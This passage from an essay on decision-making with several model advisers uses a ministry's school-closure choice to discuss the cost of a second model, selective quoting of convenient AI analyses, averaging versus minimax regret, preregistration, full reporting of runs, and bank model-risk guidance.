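Delay can do much more harm. If infections double every five days and the ministry waits two extra days for B's report, it will act when there are about 32% more infections. A company considering a merger could probably wait those two days with little harm, so the same panel might suit the company but not the ministry.

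Comparing analyses also takes attention away from the problem itself. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that a technique like ACH can shift analysts' attention from the subject to the procedure, and that the best analysts may therefore lose the most, though they have not tested this. Heuer thought it an advantage that ACH, his method, makes analysts spend more time on explanations they consider unlikely. Both could be right, since the extra time helps only if one of those explanations turns out to matter.

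People also dislike conflicting advice even when it leaves them no more uncertain. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally prefer two sources that agree on a vague estimate to two that give precise but contradictory estimates, and consider the conflicting sources less credible. Suppose A and C both estimate that closing schools would reduce admissions by between 10% and 30%. The minister may well find this more reassuring than an estimate of 30% from A and 10% from C, although the range is the same.

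Professionals react similarly, and their reaction can affect prices. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting estimates than when the experts agreed on a range. For fires, the pattern was reversed.

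This dislike gives officials a reason to present disagreement as a range, which could hide what the minister most needs to know. She can't tell from "between 10% and 30%" that A assumed children would stay at home, while C's records include places where they gathered in playgrounds. A report that gives both figures and the assumption behind each is less comfortable to read, but it shows her that closing or supervising the playgrounds might matter as much as closing the schools.

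### A simple cost test

Whether to consult a second model depends on how often it would correct a bad decision, how often it would spoil a good one, and what it costs:

net gain = (chance of correcting − chance of spoiling) × value at stake − cost

Suppose a bad decision would be $10 million worse than a good one. A second model has a 5% chance of correcting the decision and a 2% chance of spoiling it, and costs $150,000 in work and delay. The expected gain is 3% of $10 million, or $300,000. Subtracting the cost leaves $150,000, so the second model is worth consulting.

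If the two models share many of their errors, the chance of correcting the decision halves to 2.5%. The expected gain falls to 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000, and the ministry loses $100,000 by consulting the second model. The decision would have to be worth more than $30 million to justify the cost, compared with $5 million in the first case.

All these figures are invented, but breaking them down shows what the ministry would need to find out:

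| | To correct a decision | To spoil a decision |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Wrong (20%) | Right (80%) |
| Second model, in those cases | Right (50%) | Wrong (10%) |
| Minister changes her mind, in those cases | 50% | 25% |
| **Overall chance** | **5%** | **2%** |

The third row matters as much as the models do. In this example, the minister is twice as likely to change her mind when the second model is right as when it is wrong. If she couldn't tell the difference and changed her mind half the time either way, the chance of spoiling a decision would rise to 4%, and the $150,000 gain would become a $50,000 loss. Paying for an aide who can judge the two reports might therefore do more good than paying for a third model.

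The $100,000 loss also depends on the assumption that the chance of spoiling a decision stays at 2% when the models share more errors. If the second model's overall accuracy stays the same but more of its errors coincide with the first model's, fewer can fall on cases where the first model is right. With the figures in the table, the chance of spoiling a decision would drop to 0.75%, and the ministry would gain $25,000 instead of losing $100,000. A second model that repeats the first one's answers therefore does little damage beyond its cost, though it is also nearly useless.

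Real rates of correction and spoiling are hard to find. The medical licensing study by Cheng and colleagues gives a rough idea. Its results imply that reading an AI analysis changed about 14.6% of answers from wrong to right and 2.8% from right to wrong. Participants had initially got more than half the questions wrong, so there was plenty to correct. Experienced officials with a good first model would have less to gain.

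The test also leaves out the main reason to consult a model as different as B, which is that it may add an option to the list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its report includes a new option, such as emergency childcare, worth $2 million more than the best one already listed. That chance is worth $100,000, enough to cancel the loss in the second case.

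## Whether rules can stop a decision-maker from picking the convenient model

B's report can give a minister a new option, but she may also quote it only because it suits her. *Selective use* means adopting whichever model's answer supports what the decision-maker already wanted. The minister's decision then follows a single model's frame, as it would have without a panel, although she can say that she consulted three models.

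### How easily AI supplies a wanted result

Most of the evidence on selective use of AI comes from research, where a scientist may want a particular result as much as a minister does. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked at studies in which a language model labels texts and a researcher then runs statistics on the labels. For example, the model marks each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researcher tests whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion.

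Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the results with those from human labels. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even among the seven best models, some combination created a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hid a real one in 68.1%.

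These figures are for someone who tries every combination of model and prompt. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 attempts, and even 90 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. A ministry with three advisers has far fewer attempts, and the models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But even when researchers weren't trying to cheat, the best models led them to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

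In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each AI analyst a dataset, a hypothesis and a quantity to estimate, and let it make every other choice in the study. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. In 4,946 runs with four models and three datasets, analysts with the same data often reached opposite conclusions.

Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were told to search hard for support. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. A minister who mentions her opinion may therefore do less damage than one who asks for evidence to back it up.

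Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced such disagreements to particular choices. They gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all the variation came from whether an agent counted shares or dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Shares and dollars are both reasonable measures of volume, so a fact-checker would have no reason to object to either.

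*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can also differ between runs with identical settings. It recommends repeating an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. That is sensible for an honest analyst, but the repeated runs also give a dishonest one more results to choose from.

### Three models, three best policies

Suppose the ministry turns each adviser's forecast into a loss on a common scale, on which higher numbers are worse. The numbers are invented.

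| Action | A | B | C | Average | Average with a near-copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 20 | 90 | 50 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| Close partly | 45 | 55 | 40 | **46.7** | 48.75 |
| Stay open | 100 | 20 | 45 | 55.0 | **46.25** |

Each action is best under one model, so the minister can defend any of them by citing an adviser. Averaging the models gives a single answer, partial closure, but an official can change it by adding a copy of one model, even though the copy adds no new information about schools. If the official adds another economic model that gives the same figures as B, the average favours staying open. Adding a near-copy of A instead makes full closure the best choice, with 45 against 46.25 for partial closure.

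Suppose an official at a ministry adds a copy of one model, which shifts the average of the models' answers. Counting related models as one family, as some climate scientists do, would restore the original average. But the ministry would first have to notice that the models were related, and the official has no reason to mention it.

### A rule that ignores copies

*Minimax regret* is a decision rule that uses no average. An action's regret under a model is the extra loss from choosing it instead of the best action under that model:

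regret = loss of the action − lowest loss of any action under the same model

The ministry finds the largest regret for each action and chooses the action for which that figure is smallest.

| Action | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Close partly | 25 | 35 | 0 | **35** |
| Stay open | 80 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

Partial closure wins. Adding one near-copy of B, or a hundred, would only repeat the column of 70, 35 and 0, so each option's largest regret would stay the same.

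Manski's *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) sets out the case for this rule, which he first made with Sanstad and DeCanio in 2021. Climate modellers combined their forecasts partly because they thought policymakers needed a single one. But there is no compelling justification for weighting every model equally, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has acknowledged in a report that no universal, robust method of weighting exists. Manski and his co-authors argued that the choice of policy shouldn't depend on weights nobody can defend. They proposed keeping all the models instead of averaging them, and choosing the policy that minimises the largest regret.

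In 2022 the same three economists extended the method to a disagreement about values. Economists disagree about the discount rate, which determines how much costs to future generations count today, so the calculation covered the range of rates in the literature as well as several climate models. The ministry could use the same approach, because its advisers disagree partly about how much lost lessons matter. The climate calculation was fairly simple, however, and left out other large uncertainties, such as how much damage a given amount of warming does. It also measured welfare by total economic output, regardless of who receives it.

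Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that scientists often feel obliged to pick one theory when the data fit several. He quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that this choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". When the choice is arbitrary, it is easy to pick the convenient theory. A decision rule that works with all the theories at once removes the need to pick one.

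The argument applies only when there are no credible probabilities. If the ministry had a long record showing that A's forecasts were usually right and B's usually wrong, it should give A more weight.

### Where minimax regret can go wrong

The choice can depend on an option that nobody would pick. Suppose an official adds "stay open with a longer school day", with a loss of 150 under A, −30 under B (a net gain) and 60 under C. Because B's best figure is now −30 instead of 20, every other action's regret under B rises by 50:

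| Action | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 70 | 120 |
| Close partly | **35** | 85 |
| Stay open | 80 | **80** |
| Stay open with a longer day | – | 130 |

Adding the new option makes staying open win under minimax regret, even though the new option comes last. Adding it would not have changed the averages of the three original actions. So an official can manipulate an average by adding models, and minimax regret by adding options.

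One extreme model can also decide the result under minimax regret. Suppose adviser D forecasts losses of 20 for full closure, 95 for partial closure and 200 for staying open. Partial closure's largest regret is then 75, so the rule picks full closure, whose largest regret is 70. Adding D to A, B and C also gives full closure the lowest average loss. But with 33 models like each of A, B and C, plus one D, partial closure again has the lower average loss, at 47.2 against 53.0 for full closure. Minimax regret still picks full closure, because the other 99 models don't change the regrets calculated from D's forecasts.

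Somebody therefore has to decide whether model D is credible enough to include, which amounts to giving it a weight of one or zero. That may be easier to settle than a dispute over exact weights, since officials only have to agree on whether a model is plausible, not on how plausible it is.

The losses can also be incomplete. A's loss for closing is low partly because A doesn't count lost lessons, so the calculation proceeds as if A had found that none would be lost. The ministry should fill such gaps first, for example by adding B's estimate of lost lessons to A's figures. It would then have to say how many lost lessons are as bad as one hospital admission, a number many ministers would rather not publish. Manski argues that sound policy requires putting numbers on such trade-offs. He criticises two American climate reports for failing to do so. One described the damage from warming but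 not the cost of cutting emissions, while the other stressed the cost and played down the damage.

### Naming the models and the rule beforehand

Since every decision rule has a weak point, the ministry could at least choose its rule before it knows which answer the rule will give. Medical researchers have tried this on a large scale through *preregistration*, which means recording a study's plan before the results are in, including the main outcome that will show whether a treatment worked. A public register of trials opened in the United States in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because improvements in ordinary care could also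 have made new treatments look less useful.

A plan does little unless someone compares it with the final report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did so for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of the trials, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones enough to call for a correction.

The evidence for AI models is less direct. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering every model and prompt and reporting all the results, so that researchers can't choose among them afterwards. In their study, restricting the choice to seven models made false results harder to obtain, but those seven were also the most accurate, so part of the improvement may have come from better labels.

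The ministry's plan would need to specify the version of each model, the prompt, the number of runs, the scale for losses and the decision rule. The list of options is harder to fix in advance, since the ministry consults different models partly to find options it hadn't thought of. It could let each adviser propose options, then close the list before anyone calculates a loss. Gao and Xiao follow a similar order in their system for checking published studies. One AI agent lists the possible analytical choices for a study, a second rejects the invalid ones, and a third calculates results only after that.

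Such lists are never complete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work did not fit the fixed list of choices, and one unlisted choice shifted a conclusion. Outbreaks also bring surprises, such as a new variant that makes A's simulation useless. The plan should allow changes, as long as officials record each one and the reason for it before they see the new results.

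### Reporting every answer

If the ministry publishes all three reports, a minister who quotes only B will face questions about A and C. Bertran and colleagues want scientists to follow a similar norm by publishing the full range of results and the exact prompts alongside any AI-generated analysis.

Gao and Xiao ran their checking system on ten studies from a leading management journal and reproduced every study's original estimates. In two of the ten, the published result was not statistically significant in any analysis that the system rated as valid. In five, the text described a finding as robust when the study's own data did not support this. AI agents decided which analyses were valid, and human experts might have judged some differently. Each check cost only tens of dollars, so expense is no longer a good reason for reporting just one analysis.

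Full reporting has to include repeated runs. Suppose a chatbot recommends closure in 30% of runs, and an official who wants closure can run it up to five times. The chance of getting at least one recommendation to close is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The official can then delete the other runs and show an unedited answer. To prevent this, someone else, such as the ministry's records office or the model's supplier, has to keep the log.

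An official could also make the answers agree before publishing them. After the agents in the trading study had finished their reports, Gao and Xiao had other AI agents review them, which left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. They then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and the spread collapsed, largely because the agents imitated what they saw. A ministry that published only the last round would appear to have a near-unanimous panel. It should publish the reports its advisers wrote before they saw anyone else's.

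Even then, the minister may be quite safe in quoting B if A's forecast is on page 200 of an annex.

### Independent challenge in banks

Banks have long faced a version of this problem, because a model that shows less risk lets them take more of it. American regulators expect someone other than a model's developers to question it. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies to replace a text from 2011. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with three qualities:

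- the expertise to judge the model
- enough independence to stay objective
- the standing and influence to get it changed

The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods. A panel that contains B and its near-copy carries this risk. The ministry may find standing the hardest requirement to meet. A university epidemiologist may be independent and expert but have no power to make the minister wait for A's report.

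The guidance has limited force. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI (including chatbots) and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

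In November the same office published a separate framework for its examiners that does cover them. In it, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and lists independent challenge among 16 areas to consider. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. ("Super intelligence" is the current American administration's term for AI.)

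A required review can fail to stop a bank from picking the convenient model. In January 2012, nine months after regulators issued the earlier guidance, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit that had exceeded a risk limit switched to a new model. This halved the unit's estimated risk, from $132 million to $66 million, and put it back under the limit. The bank's model reviewers had approved the switch. The unit's trades later lost at least $6.2 billion, and the bank returned to the old model that May. One case can't show how often such reviews succeed, and convenient models that reviewers reject rarely make the news.

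### Who chooses the advisers

Independent review of each model doesn't help much if the minister chooses which models to consult. Team B's members came from one side of a dispute, and Manski describes two recent climate panels with the same problem. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report it had commissioned from five scientists, all known for disputing mainstream climate research. That September the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published a report by a committee of 16 that included no such critics.

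Manski faults both bodies for mixing science with advocacy. That criticism treats them too much alike, because a committee doesn't have to reserve seats for a view that the evidence supports poorly. His stronger complaint is that the Academies' report mentioned the Energy Department's report only briefly, without discussing its content, so readers of both could not learn from the Academies where the critics had gone wrong.

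The ministry could have an outside body, such as a national academy or an auditor, select its advisers. It could also let the minister and her critics each name one, which would make it difficult to leave out an unwelcome view. But under minimax regret, this would give either side a reason to nominate an extreme model like D.

### Written reasons for setting a model aside

A minister is sometimes right to ignore a model's advice. A rule that forced her to count every model equally would stop her from dismissing bad models as well as inconvenient ones. The usual compromise is to let her set a model aside if she explains why in writing.

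A decision-maker can easily invent reasons to reject a model after seeing its recommendation. A useful test is whether the reason would still apply if the model had recommended the opposite. "A's hospital data are three weeks old" passes this test, but "A is alarmist" fails. The ministry could also have reviewers judge each model's data and method before they see its recommendation.

The closest evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues, who had a separate AI model read the full record of each run and reject those with serious flaws. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which analysts were told to find support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. This narrowed the gap between the groups' conclusions but did not close it, because some of the slanted analyses broke no methodological rule. Reviewers can probably catch a minister who dismisses A for a bad reason, but they will find it harder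 to object when she makes a fair criticism of A without mentioning that it applies equally to B.

### Choosing the panel to get the answer

All these safeguards can work as intended and still produce the answer the minister wanted, because somebody has to choose the panel. With the same invented losses, the largest regrets depend on which advisers the ministry consults:

| Panel | Close | Close partly | Stay open |
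|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 70 | **35** | 80 |
| A and C | **10** | 25 | 80 |
| B and C | 70 | 35 | **5** |

Adding copies of a model doesn't change the result under minimax regret, but leaving a model out can reverse it. An official who wants the schools to stay open can name B and C to the panel months in advance, publish both reports in full and apply the rule exactly. The official never has to give written reasons for setting A aside, because A was never on the panel. If an outside body chooses the advisers, the official can still get this panel by influencing who sits on that body.

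The ministry can make a convenient choice of model harder to hide by publishing a list of the models it considered and didn't use, and showing how the result would change with each of them included. But the official who chooses the models may also draw up that list, and it can't include models that nobody has built.

Appointing a standing panel of models between outbreaks gives some further protection, because the ministry may not know which answer will be convenient when the next one comes. This only works if the official has no fixed view on closures, since a minister who has opposed every closure so far already knows which model to leave out.
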